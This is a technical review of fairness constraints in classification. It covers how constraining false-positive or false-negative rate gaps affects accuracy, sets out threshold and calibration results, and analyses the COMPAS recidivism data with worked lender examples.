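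Some benchmarks report a baseline. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) compares 18 variants of fair classifiers with an unconstrained logistic regression trained on each dataset. Researchers have no settled rule for choosing datasets and measures. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys 341 publications, partly because earlier reviewers had found that choice unclear.

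In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) recommends checking the baseline disparity before intervening. Narla applied Fairlearn's tool for setting group-specific thresholds in eight evaluations, in areas including criminal justice, lending and education, and measured demographic parity gaps. The tool reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset where the baseline gap was above 0.2, but increased it in 3 of the 4 where the baseline gap was below 0.05.

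The proof that a slack constraint changes nothing assumes that the baseline and the constrained classifier have the same objective, which was not true in Narla's comparison. Narla's tool chose thresholds to maximize balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of positives and negatives that a classifier gets right, whereas the baselines came from ordinary training. Moving the thresholds could therefore improve balanced accuracy even when the baseline was already fair enough. The tool also fitted the thresholds to the training data, and thresholds that equalize the groups there may not do so on new people.

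Four cases are too few to show how often this harm occurs, and they concern demographic parity, not error rates. Measurement problems also affected the high-disparity group. All five of its failures became improvements when Narla either set a minimum group size or fitted the thresholds on held-out data. Still, the results are a good reason to leave a small gap alone unless the chosen method is known to keep the baseline unchanged when it already meets the constraint.

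### Zero tolerance and sampling noise

At ε = 0, any non-zero gap makes the constraint bind. The lender could equalize its FPRs by refusing five more of group A's defaulters or by approving eight more of group B's. Either change is small and would have little effect on the lender's main problem, which is that it wrongly refuses 80 repayers in group B.

Sampling noise can also make a slack constraint bind. Suppose the lender's true FPR gap is 0.01, with the standard error of 0.017 found earlier. In nearly a third of samples of that size, the measured gap would exceed a tolerance of ε = 0.02, and the algorithm would adjust the classifier to remove a difference that is partly due to chance. With ε = 0.05, this would happen in about 1% of samples. Setting the tolerance well above the standard error makes such adjustments much less likely.

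Noise causes a different problem when a constraint is binding. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (Xue, Sun and Yurochkin, 2023) shows that a classifier trained to meet a binding constraint on a large sample will violate it in the wider population about half the time. The optimizer stops at the limit, so the true gap is about as likely to fall just outside it as just inside. In 100 repeated runs on Adult with a demographic parity constraint, ordinary training violated the constraint about half the time. Raising the success rate to 95% added about two percentage points to the error rate.

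The paper's proof assumes that every multiplier is positive, which excludes slack constraints (the paper calls them "extraneous"). An engineer often doesn't know in advance which constraints will bind, so the paper proposes solving the problem first without a safety margin to see which ones do, then again with a margin on those constraints only. This works if the sample is large enough to identify the binding constraints correctly. With ε = 0.02, the lender would too often misjudge from its sample whether the FPR constraint binds.

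Noise also limits how much a short curve can show. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on COMPAS with limits on both the FNR gap and the demographic parity gap. The unconstrained FNR gap was 0.18. With tolerances of 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06, the FNR gaps on test data were 0.044, 0.035, 0.007 and 0.032, even after averaging over ten random splits. The strictest tolerance left the largest gap, which exceeded the tolerance. All four classifiers clearly improved on 0.18, but if the unconstrained gap had been 0.03, the constraint's effect would have been indistinguishable from this variation.

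The baseline is one of many classifiers that the same method could have produced. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes variance between trained models as a significant and neglected source of error in fair classification. A related paper, *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), argues that so many individual predictions are arbitrary that fairness and accuracy metrics may deserve little weight in practice. Even without accepting that conclusion, an engineer has reason to retrain the baseline on several samples before deciding that a gap is near zero.

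### Proxies that miss the true gap

A proxy constraint can be slack when the true gap is large. For example, suppose two groups of equal size each have 100 people in the negative class. The classifier wrongly flags 10 people in the first group, each at a distance of 3 from the decision boundary, and 30 in the second, each at a distance of 1. The distances add up to 30 in both groups, so the covariance that Zafar and colleagues use for the FPR is zero, even though the FPRs are 0.10 and 0.30. A sweep that starts from c* = 0 would leave this 20-point gap unchanged.

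Liu and Vicente found a milder mismatch on COMPAS. Their positive class is people who do not reoffend, so their FNR is what most papers on COMPAS call the FPR. Their most accurate classifier wrongly predicted reoffending for 35% of the black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 17.5% of the white ones. After they reduced the covariance proxy to zero, the rates were 28% and 23%, which left a gap of five points.

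They suggest that the sample may have been too small to estimate the covariance well. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, because they trained and tested on the whole dataset, so they computed the covariance and the error rates from the same people. A simpler explanation is that the covariance depends on how far misclassified people are from the boundary, while an error rate only counts them.

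Khatti and colleagues use a proxy that is closer to a count of positive labels. They replace each yes-or-no label with a smooth score between 0 and 1 that rises steeply near the decision threshold. If everyone's score is within γ of 0 or 1, and the two groups' average scores differ by at most ε, then the groups' true shares of positive labels differ by at most ε + γ. With ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.01, the true gap cannot exceed 0.03. A limit on the covariance gives no such guarantee, because distances from the boundary are unbounded and a few extreme cases can offset many ordinary ones.

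The proof covers demographic parity, but an engineer could apply the same result to the negative class alone, where the difference in positive labels is the FPR gap. In practice, models that used an ordinary sigmoid curve fell well short of the requested fairness level, but after the curve was made 50 times steeper, the requested and actual levels matched closely.

An engineer who uses a proxy should therefore measure the true gap before and after training. The baseline's proxy can be near zero when its true gap is large, as in the example of the two groups, or large when the true gap is small. In the second case, the constraint changes the classifier, and may reduce its accuracy, even though there was little gap to fix.

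### A slack constraint as a safeguard

Engineers may still have a good reason to include a constraint they know is slack, because whether it binds depends on what else they require of the classifier. Suppose the lender also constrains its FNR gap, and lowers the threshold for group B until it approves 80% of that group's repayers. It will also approve more of B's defaulters. If their approval rate rises from 9% to 16%, the FPR gap changes from 0.01 to −0.06, and an FPR constraint with ε = 0.02 now binds.

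OmniFair's algorithm for several constraints starts with every λ at zero, adjusts the λ of the most violated constraint while holding the others fixed, and then checks all the constraints again. Zhang and colleagues warn that fixing one constraint can break another that the model had already met. They can't prove that the process always ends with a model that meets every constraint, so they stop it after five rounds per constraint.

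*Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification* gives a similar reason for constraining both error rates: to stop a classifier from reducing one kind of unfairness by increasing the other. The second constraint doesn't affect accuracy if it stays slack, but it can lower accuracy substantially if it starts to bind. In Zafar and colleagues' first synthetic dataset, group-specific thresholds closed the FPR gap but opened an FNR gap of 0.21. Adding the FNR constraint reduced that gap to 0.02 and lowered accuracy from 85% to 80%, even though the baseline had met the FNR constraint before it was imposed.

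This is a reason to add the slack constraint to a binding one, but not to use it alone. An FPR constraint alone protects the lender against a gap that might appear later, perhaps after retraining, but does nothing about the existing gap.

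## What closing one gap does to the other gap and to accuracy

Suppose the hypothetical lender constrains the gap it actually has, the FNR gap of −0.20. This constraint binds, so the lender has to approve more of group B's repayers or fewer of group A's. It cannot tell repayers from defaulters with certainty, so the number of defaulters it approves will also change.

### Moving along the ROC curve

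A score yields a different classifier at every threshold. A group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots them, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical. If the threshold is so high that nobody passes, the group is at the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, the group moves up and to the right until everybody passes. Changing a group's threshold therefore only trades one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, the lender needs a better score, one with a higher curve.

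The slope of the curve gives the terms of the trade. Suppose people right at the threshold have a chance q of being positive, and the group's base rate is p. Lowering the threshold slightly lets in q positives for every 1 − q negatives. Dividing each by the size of its class gives

slope = q/(1 − q) × (1 − p)/p.

A lender that wants to minimize errors sets the threshold at q = 0.5. In group B, with a base rate of 0.20, the slope there is 4, so one more point of FPR brings four more points of TPR. Lowering the threshold further reduces q and therefore the slope, so each additional point of FPR brings a smaller gain in TPR.

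Hardt and colleagues use these curves to explain why equalizing one error rate is easy and equalizing both is hard. Equal FNRs require the two groups to be at the same height. Every curve runs from the bottom to the top, so the lender can always find a threshold for each group that does this. The lender can equalize FPRs in the same way, by matching the groups' horizontal positions. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, and the two curves may meet only at the corners, where the lender refuses everyone or approves everyone. By choosing at random between thresholds, the lender can also reach points below a curve, so it can use any point that lies below both curves. If one group's curve is lower throughout, the lender can't use a point above that curve for either group.

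### Two ways to close the lender's gap

The lender can lower B's threshold until B's FNR is 0.20, or raise A's until A's FNR is 0.40. Suppose the curves give these results:

| | Baseline | Lower B's threshold | Raise A's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives, A | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| False positives, A | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| False negatives, B | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| False positives, B | 72 | 152 | 72 |
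| FNR in A and B | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.40 |
| FPR in A and B | 0.10, 0.09 | 0.10, 0.19 | 0.04, 0.09 |
| FNR gap (A − B) | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| FPR gap (A − B) | 0.01 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Accuracy | 84.9% | 82.9% | 81.4% |

Lowering B's threshold gives loans to 40 more repayers and 80 more defaulters. The FPR gap goes from almost zero to −0.09, and a defaulter in group B is now nearly twice as likely to get a loan as one in group A. How much the FPR gap and accuracy change depends on B's curve. The earlier example of a slack constraint assumed a better score, with which the same change would raise B's FPR only to 0.16. Accuracy would then be 84.1% and the FPR gap −0.06.

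Raising A's threshold is levelling down. The lender refuses 100 more repayers and 30 more defaulters in group A, and nobody in group B gets a loan who didn't before. The constraint is equally satisfied either way, so the choice depends on what else the lender is maximizing. Accuracy favors lowering B's threshold, but profit may not. If a default costs k times what a repaid loan earns, lowering B's threshold changes profit by 40 − 80k, and raising A's changes it by 30k − 100. Levelling down is the better deal once k exceeds about 1.3. The lender that Hardt and colleagues studied, with its 82% cut-off, has a k of about 4.6. (A lender with such costs would also have started from higher thresholds than this one, so the sum is only a rough guide.)

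Closing both gaps lowers accuracy further. Group A has a lower FPR than group B at both known TPRs (0.04 against 0.09 at a TPR of 0.60, and 0.10 against 0.19 at a TPR of 0.80), so equalized odds moves A down to B's curve. Of B's two known points, the one with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.19 gives higher overall accuracy. B is already at that point after its threshold falls, so the second step changes only group A's results. The lender approves 45 more defaulters in group A, partly by lottery, and accuracy drops from 82.9% to about 80.7%.

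### Zafar's three synthetic datasets

A classifier that cannot use group membership cannot set a separate threshold for each group. If it is linear, it draws one straight boundary through the feature space. Sliding that boundary trades false negatives against false positives in the same direction for both groups, so treating the groups differently usually requires rotating it, which means changing the relative weights of the features.

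To show the consequences, Zafar and colleagues built three datasets, one for each sign pattern. Each has 10,000 people described by two numerical features, with 2,500 in each combination of group and class, so the base rate is 50% in both groups. The positive class has no real-world meaning. They trained logistic regressions on half of the data, tested them on the other half, and averaged the results over five random splits.

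The table compares their covariance constraint, trained without group membership, with the group-specific thresholds of Hardt and colleagues. Each cell lists accuracy, FPR gap and FNR gap, in that order. Each gap is group 0's rate minus group 1's.

| Dataset | Constraint | Without group membership | Group-specific thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: FPR differs | None | 0.85, 0.19, 0.00 | |
| | FPR | 0.80, 0.02, 0.00 | 0.85, 0.00, 0.21 |
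| | Both | | 0.80, 0.00, 0.02 |
| 2: opposite signs | None | 0.78, −0.16, 0.19 | |
| | FPR | 0.75, −0.01, 0.01 | 0.80, 0.00, 0.03 |
| | FNR | 0.75, −0.01, 0.01 | 0.80, 0.03, 0.00 |
| | Both | 0.75, −0.01, 0.01 | 0.79, 0.00, −0.01 |
| 3: same sign | None | 0.80, 0.25, 0.14 | |
| | FPR | 0.77, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.78, 0.01, 0.44 |
| | FNR | 0.77, 0.55, 0.04 | 0.79, 0.41, 0.02 |
| | Both | 0.69, −0.01, 0.06 | 0.67, 0.02, 0.00 |

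In the first dataset, the positives of both groups come from the same distribution. Any rule that uses only the two features therefore misses the same share of positives in each group, apart from sampling noise, so the group-blind classifier can close the FPR gap without opening an FNR gap. It rotates the boundary so that fewer of group 0's negatives fall on the positive side and more of group 1's do. Many of those group 1 negatives had been classified correctly, and accuracy falls by five points.

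Group-specific thresholds do not have this protection. They raise the threshold for group 0, which had too many false positives, and this gives it too many false negatives. A second version of Zafar's method, which uses group membership as a feature, has the same problem, with an accuracy of 0.85 and an FNR gap of 0.25. With both constraints, its accuracy is 0.83, but an FPR gap of 0.07 remains.

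It would be a mistake to conclude that the group-using methods closed the FPR gap for free. They matched the baseline's accuracy of 0.85, but the baseline had less information, and an unconstrained classifier that used group membership might have done better than 0.85. (The distributions printed for this dataset also cannot be quite right. Group 0's two classes are so close together that a straight boundary missing only 14% of the positives would flag more than half of the negatives, while the paper reports 25%.)

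The effect of rotation is clearest in the second dataset. Group 1 is a copy of group 0, shifted by three units along the second feature in both classes. A linear rule that ignores group membership can equalize either error rate only by giving the second feature no weight, which equalizes the other rate too. This is why all three constraints produced the same classifier. The first feature alone can separate the classes with 75% accuracy, which is what Zafar and colleagues measured.

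With group-specific thresholds, a classifier can cancel the shift and still use both features. The best possible accuracy is then about 81%, and the measured accuracy was 80%, above the baseline's 78%. So the group-blind classifier lost three points because it ignored group membership. When group membership can be used, the most accurate classifier on this dataset has no gap in either rate.

One adjustment can also narrow both gaps when base rates differ. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows this with a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At any common threshold, the first group has the higher FPR and the lower FNR. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its FPR to 26.9%, level with the first group's, and lowers its FNR to 26.6%. It also makes the second group's positive labels less reliable. By Chouldechova's identity, only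 about 54% of them would then be correct, compared with about 73% in the first group if its FNR is also near 27%.

In the third dataset, group 0 is harder to classify. The centers of its two classes are 3.2 units apart, compared with 7.6 in group 1, and the baseline is right about 70% of the time in group 0 and 90% in group 1. Here, constraining either gap alone widens the other. To find more of group 0's positives, the classifier has to move the boundary towards group 0's negatives, so it mislabels many of those negatives as positive.

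In this dataset, constraining either rate without using group membership gives an accuracy of 0.77, but the effect on the other gap differs. Constraining the FPR raises the FNR gap from 0.14 to 0.19, while constraining the FNR raises the FPR gap from 0.25 to 0.55. An engineer who checked only accuracy and the chosen gap would not notice this difference. With group-specific thresholds, the two choices are about equally bad.

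Constraining both rates lowered accuracy to 0.69 or 0.67, because group 1 had to share group 0's error rates, which were already about 30%. The version of Zafar's method that uses group membership kept an accuracy of 0.77, but only by leaving an FPR gap of 0.14. The penalty loop did far worse, with an accuracy of 0.38, lower than a coin toss would get, and an FPR gap of −0.43.

These datasets have equal base rates and simple distributions, so we can infer little about real data from the size of the effects. The directions of the effects are more useful because they follow from the geometry.

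### Why a calibrated score can equalize only one error measure

So far the lender has made yes-or-no decisions. Many risk tools instead report a probability and leave the decision to someone else, such as a judge. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) asked in *On Fairness and Calibration* whether such a score can have equal errors across groups and remain calibrated in each.

They first extend the two error rates to scores. The generalized FPR is the average score among the negatives, and the generalized FNR is the average of one minus the score among the positives. If every score is 0 or 1, these are the ordinary rates.

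Now take all the people in a group who have a score of s. If the score is calibrated, a share s of them are positives, and each adds 1 − s to the group's false-negative total. The remaining 1 − s are negatives, and each adds s to the false-positive total. Both totals come to s(1 − s) per person. They match at every score, so they match for the whole group, whose base rate is p:

(1 − p) × generalized FPR = p × generalized FNR.

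The base rate thus fixes the ratio between the two errors. On a graph with one error on each axis, all the calibrated scores for a group lie on a line through the origin, and groups with different base rates have different lines. The lines meet only at the origin, where the score is perfect. If engineers equalize the generalized FNRs, the two groups are at the same height on different lines, so their generalized FPRs must differ. Pleiss and colleagues prove that a calibrated score can equalize one weighted sum of the errors across groups, but only a perfect score can equalize two distinct ones.

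Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a short proof for the two rates. Suppose positives have an average score of m₁ in both groups and negatives an average of m₀. A calibrated score averages to the base rate, so a group with base rate p satisfies p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives d = d × (m₁ − m₀), where d is the difference in base rates. Since the base rates differ, m₁ − m₀ must be 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every positive must score 1 and every negative 0.

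The second invented lender, whose scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are calibrated, shows how much equalizing even one error rate can reduce accuracy. Group C has a base rate of 0.56, a generalized FPR of 0.405 and a generalized FNR of 0.318. Group D has a base rate of 0.44, a generalized FPR of 0.318 and a generalized FNR of 0.405. The lender wants equal generalized FNRs and has no better score for D, so it has to make C's score worse.

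Pleiss and colleagues' algorithm closes one gap by withholding information. It picks people in the better-off group at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate, which keeps the score calibrated. To close the gap in generalized FNR by raising C's rate to 0.405, the lender has to replace the scores of 71% of group C, discarding most of what it knew about the group. C's generalized FPR rises to 0.515 as a result, and the gap in that rate more than doubles, from 0.087 to 0.197.

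C's generalized FNR fixes its position on the line, so no calibrated alternative has lower errors. Pleiss and colleagues find their own solution hard to defend, because it helps nobody in the worse-off group and leaves individual outcomes to chance.

They tried the method on three datasets:

- On Adult, where a positive earns over $50,000, they equalized the generalized FNR between women and men. This was feasible, but it widened the FPR gap and increased errors overall.
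- On heart-disease records of 906 adults, they compared the middle-aged with seniors and counted a false negative as three times as bad as a false positive. The groups' weighted costs were already almost equal, so the constraint was close to slack and cost little.
- On COMPAS, they wanted equal generalized FPRs for black and white defendants, and no calibrated solution existed. Even giving every white defendant the white base rate as a score would not have raised the white FPR to the black one.

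The COMPAS result limits calibrated scores, but decisions based on them are less constrained. A judge or lender can equalize either error rate of the decisions by applying different thresholds to different groups, without changing the score. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that a calibrated score can even lead a rational decision-maker, who has no reason to look at group membership, to decisions with equal error rates. These decisions still have to be less accurate than the most accurate ones possible.

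Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, require positive and negative labels each to be equally reliable across groups, and find the most accurate randomized classifier that meets this requirement. Applying a single threshold to the scores generally does not meet it, even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. The paper also identifies which of the classifiers that meet it comes closest to equalized odds. That classifier's departure from equal error rates is the smallest an organization can achieve while keeping its labels equally reliable.

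### The optimal thresholds

The first invented lender closed its gap by changing one group's threshold, but changing both groups' thresholds usually reduces accuracy less. An applicant with a 51% chance of repaying is almost as likely to default as to repay, so refusing that applicant barely lowers accuracy, and the same is true of approving one with a 49% chance. The lender should therefore begin with applicants in both groups whose chance of repaying is close to 50%.

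Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, work out exactly how far to go. They assume that the classifier knows each person's true probability of being positive and may use group membership. For an FNR constraint, the most accurate classifier approves people whose probability exceeds

1/(2 − tN/P₁) in the group with the higher TPR, and

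1/(2 + tN/P₂) in the other group,

where N is the number of people, P₁ and P₂ are the numbers of positives in the two groups, and t is the smallest value that brings the gap within ε. If the baseline already complies, t is zero and both thresholds are 0.5.

For the lender, the thresholds are 1/(2 − 4t) in group A and 1/(2 + 10t) in group B. At t = 0.05 they are 0.56 and 0.40. B's threshold moves further because B has fewer repayers, so each approved repayer raises the group's TPR more. OmniFair's weights of 0.8 and 1.5 give the same thresholds, because when repayers have weight w, an applicant is worth approving if their chance of repayment exceeds 1/(1 + w).

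For an FPR constraint, the formula instead uses the numbers of negatives, M₁ and M₂. The threshold is (1 + tN/M₁)/(2 + tN/M₁) in the group with the higher FPR and (1 − tN/M₂)/(2 − tN/M₂) in the other. At t = 0.05, the lender's thresholds would be 0.55 and 0.47.

Like any multiplier, t also gives the rate at which accuracy falls as the gap closes. At t = 0.05, closing one more percentage point of the gap lowers accuracy by about 0.05 points. This rate starts at zero and rises as the gap shrinks. Zeng and colleagues prove that the accuracy loss is a convex function of the gap, so each further reduction of the same size lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. This is a practical argument for a tolerance above zero, which lets the lender avoid the reductions that lower accuracy most.

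The formulas also explain the results of group-specific thresholds on Zafar's datasets. Tightening either constraint raises the threshold in one group and lowers it in the other. Zeng and colleagues prove that this moves the TPR gap and the FPR gap in the same direction. If one group has both the higher TPR and the higher FPR, so that the FNR and FPR gaps have opposite signs, the same threshold change shrinks both gaps until one reaches zero. If a group has the higher TPR and the lower FPR, as group 1 did on the third dataset, closing one gap widens the other.

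When the lender constrains both gaps, Zeng and colleagues first check whether the best classifier under either constraint alone also meets the other. If it does, it is the answer. Otherwise both constraints bind, and both gaps end exactly at the limit. This happens to the invented lender with ε = 0.02. The FPR constraint alone is slack, and bringing the FNR gap to −0.02 would push the FPR gap below −0.02, whichever thresholds the lender moved. At the optimum both gaps are −0.02, so group B still has slightly higher rates of both kinds of error.

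Zeng and colleagues' formula for two constraints gives each group a single fixed threshold. This is hard to reconcile with the ROC curves when ε is very small. If the curves meet only at the corners, fixed thresholds can bring the groups' error rates close together only near those corners, where the classifier is almost useless. A lender that randomizes, as Hardt and colleagues propose, can do much better.

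Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, avoid the problem by working with the curves directly. They search the points each group can reach by mixing thresholds for the pair that satisfies every constraint with the lowest loss. When the constraints are limits on the FPR and FNR, the search is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. On COMPAS and on ACSIncome, a census dataset, they met tolerances for demographic parity, equalized odds and equal PPVs at the same time, with a loss of accuracy close to the minimum. The impossibility results rule out exact equality on all of these measures but allow small gaps.

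When the classifier can't use group membership, Zeng and colleagues show that the best cut-off varies from person to person instead of being fixed for each group. It depends on the estimated probability that someone with those features belongs to each group and is positive. Under the lender's FNR constraint, applicants who look like group A's repayers would face a higher cut-off, and those who look like group B's would face a lower one. The rotation on Zafar's datasets is a special case of this. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the result to several characteristics at once, such as race and sex, and adjusts each person's cut-off by a weighted sum of the probabilities of belonging to each group.

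*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) uses the same threshold rules for either error rate and lets the engineer adjust t after training, so the lender could compare the accuracy at several tolerances before choosing one. A harder problem is that nobody knows the true probabilities the formulas require. Hardt and colleagues prove that a score close to the true probabilities gives a nearly optimal fair classifier, but Jiang and Dobriban found that estimating the probabilities and thresholds can be very sensitive to noise. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) estimates the best achievable trade-off from soft labels, which record a probability for each person instead of a yes or no. With that estimate, an engineer could tell whether a loss of accuracy comes from the constraint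 itself or from a poor method of meeting it.

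## COMPAS: both gaps are large and point in opposite directions

In Zafar and colleagues' second synthetic dataset, the two gaps had opposite signs, and closing either one closed both. COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending, shows a similar pattern in real data. It wrongly rates black defendants as risky more often than white ones, and it misses white reoffenders more often than black ones. An engineer could reasonably constrain either gap, so COMPAS is a good test of how much the choice matters.

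### The Broward County data

Northpointe, now named Equivant, developed COMPAS, which Broward County, Florida, used mainly to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), the investigative news organization ProPublica obtained the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. Its reporters kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and searched public records for new arrests up to April 1, 2016. They matched people to records by name and date of birth, and found mistakes in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases.

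The positive class is people who reoffend within two years, so a positive label is bad for the defendant. In these data "reoffending" means a new arrest. ProPublica counted arrests for new crimes that led to a jail booking, but not traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court date.

Researchers use several versions of the data. ProPublica calculated its error rates on 7,214 people and fitted its regressions to a smaller sample of 6,172. Zafar and colleagues kept only the 5,278 black and white defendants. Of the 3,175 black defendants, 1,661 (52%) reoffended, as did 822 (39%) of the 2,103 white defendants.

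### Error rates of the COMPAS score itself

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe describes 1 to 4 as low risk. ProPublica treated scores of 5 or higher as positive labels. It published counts for black defendants, white defendants and all defendants, so subtraction gives the rates for the remaining defendants, who include Hispanic, Asian and Native American people. The gaps below come from the unrounded rates.

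| | Black | White | Others | Black − white | White − others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new offense: FPR | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Any new offense: FNR | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.58 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Violent offense: FPR | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Violent offense: FNR | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.55 | −0.24 | 0.07 |

Both gaps between black and white defendants are about 20 points or more for either kind of offense, but the FPR gap depends on the cut-off. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as positive, the FPR fell to 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap shrank to 11 points, but black defendants who did not reoffend went from about twice to three times as likely as white ones to get a positive label.

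A gap can also disappear when different groups are compared. On the violence score, white defendants and the remaining defendants have almost the same FPR (the 95% interval for the gap is about −0.03 to 0.03), so an FPR constraint with a tolerance of 0.05 would change nothing. The FNR gap between them is seven points, but only 87 of the remaining defendants committed a violent offense, and the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.20. That estimate is too uncertain to tell whether an FNR constraint is needed.

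Northpointe defended its score with different measures. As Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, explains, the company looked at how often each label turned out to be wrong. By that standard the groups are close: the PPV is 0.63 for black defendants and 0.59 for white ones. Chouldechova's identity shows how such similar PPVs can go with such different FPRs. The black FPR is 1.91 times the white one, and that ratio is the product of three others:

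- 1.63 from the higher base rate among black defendants
- 1.38 from the larger share of black reoffenders whom the score catches
- 0.85 from the slightly greater reliability of positive labels for black defendants

The counts show that the FPRs and FNRs are not approximately equal across races, although Zhang and colleagues write that a US court investigation found that they were. The document they cite is a reply to ProPublica by two criminal-justice academics and a court administrator.

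### The baseline model

Most research on fair classification discards the COMPAS score and trains a new model on the defendants' records. Zafar and colleagues used logistic regression with the five features ProPublica had chosen: age group, sex, race, number of prior offenses, and whether the charge was a felony. Because race is one of the features, every method they compared could use it in its decisions.

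The baseline was right 66.8% of the time, compared with 53% for predicting that nobody would reoffend. Its FPR was 0.35 for black defendants and 0.17 for white ones, a gap of 0.18. Its FNR was 0.31 for black defendants and 0.61 for white ones, a gap of −0.30.

The trained model has a larger FNR gap than the COMPAS score, probably because it flags fewer defendants. Based on its error rates, it flags about 53% of black defendants and 26% of white ones, compared with 59% and 35% for the score. The second invented lender also had a larger FNR gap when it gave fewer positive labels.

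### Results of constraining each gap

Bechavod and Ligett (2017), in *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification*, used a different method to train logistic regressions on the same 5,278 people. They added a penalty to the training loss for the difference between the two groups' average distance from the decision boundary. The averages cover only people who did not reoffend when the target is the FPR gap, and only people who did when it is the FNR gap. One version penalizes the absolute difference and the other its square.

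Each table cell lists a method's results with the FPR constraint, the FNR constraint and both together, in that order. Zafar and colleagues report signed gaps (black minus white), while Bechavod and Ligett report only absolute values.

| Method | Accuracy | FPR gap | FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tests by Zafar and colleagues**: baseline | 0.668 | 0.18 | −0.30 |
| Covariance constraint | 0.660, 0.662, 0.661 | 0.06, 0.03, 0.03 | −0.14, −0.10, −0.11 |
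| Penalty loop | 0.643, 0.660, 0.660 | 0.03, 0.00, 0.01 | −0.11, −0.07, −0.09 |
| Group-specific thresholds | 0.659, 0.653, 0.645 | 0.02, −0.06, −0.01 | −0.08, −0.01, −0.01 |
| **Tests by Bechavod and Ligett**: baseline | 0.672 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Absolute penalty | 0.660, 0.653, 0.654 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 |
| Squared penalty | 0.664, 0.661, 0.661 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.09, 0.03, 0.03 |

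Every constraint narrowed both gaps, including the gap it did not target, as expected when the gaps have opposite signs.

With the group-specific thresholds of Hardt and colleagues, equalizing one error rate leaves a gap in the other. The FNR gap starts out larger than the FPR gap, so moving the thresholds until the FPRs nearly match leaves an FNR gap of −0.08. Moving them further, until the FNRs match, makes the FPR six points higher for white defendants than for black defendants. Constraining both rates brought both gaps to −0.01 but lowered accuracy to 0.645, which means about 61 more mistakes than the baseline on a test set of 2,639 people.

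Strangely, constraining the FNR with the covariance method left a smaller FPR gap (0.03) than constraining the FPR did (0.06). The penalty loop showed the same pattern, with FPR gaps of 0.00 and 0.03 respectively. The larger FNR gap may explain part of this, because closing it takes a bigger change to the model, which also shrinks the FPR gap. Even so, constraining the FPR should be enough to close the FPR gap. Zafar and colleagues suspect that their training set of 2,639 people was too small to estimate the covariance reliably. That would not explain the penalty loop's result, since it doesn't use a covariance, but a small sample can also produce a model whose gap is closed on the training data and open on new people.

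Bechavod and Ligett didn't find this reversal. With either penalty, the FPR version left the smaller FPR gap. They also applied group-specific thresholds to a classifier already trained with a penalty, and reached an accuracy of 0.659 with both gaps at 0.01, compared with an accuracy of 0.645 from thresholds alone.

They use an artificial example to explain why it can help to consider fairness during training. Suppose group membership predicts the outcome correctly 90% of the time and one other feature does so 80% of the time. The most accurate classifier uses only group membership, so it makes the same prediction for everyone in a group. Adjusting those predictions afterwards can equalize the error rates only by changing some of them at random, because they contain no information from the other feature. Penalizing unequal error rates during training instead makes the classifier switch to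 the other feature, which gives equal error rates and 80% accuracy. Race is a much weaker predictor of reoffending than group membership is of the outcome in this example, so the advantage on COMPAS should be much smaller.

When Zhang and colleagues constrained the FNR together with demographic parity, accuracy fell from 63.9% to between 62.7% and 63.6%. At tolerances of 0.01 and 0.02, they found no model that met both constraints. Their baseline FNR gap of 0.18 is much smaller than the 0.30 in the two 2017 papers, so the size of the COMPAS gap depends on how researchers prepare the data and train the model.

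### How much of the difference is noise

Zafar and colleagues tested on half the data, or 2,639 people. At that size, the standard errors for their baseline are about 0.02 for the FPR gap, 0.03 for the FNR gap and 0.01 for accuracy. The baseline FPR and FNR gaps are eight and ten times their standard errors, so chance cannot explain them. Many of the differences between the constrained classifiers are much less certain.

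Averaging the published results over five random splits helps less than it might seem to, because all the splits come from the same 5,278 people. For a fixed classifier, the standard errors fall only to about 0.018, 0.022 and 0.007. But when two classifiers are tested on the same people, a lucky or unlucky sample affects both, so the difference between them varies less than their separate standard errors suggest. How much less depends on how often the classifiers disagree, which the published tables don't show.

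With the covariance constraint, switching the target from the FPR to the FNR changed accuracy by 0.002 (about five people), the FPR gap by 0.03, and the FNR gap by 0.04. These differences are too small to show that one target is better, and the odd reversal in the FPR gap may be due to chance.

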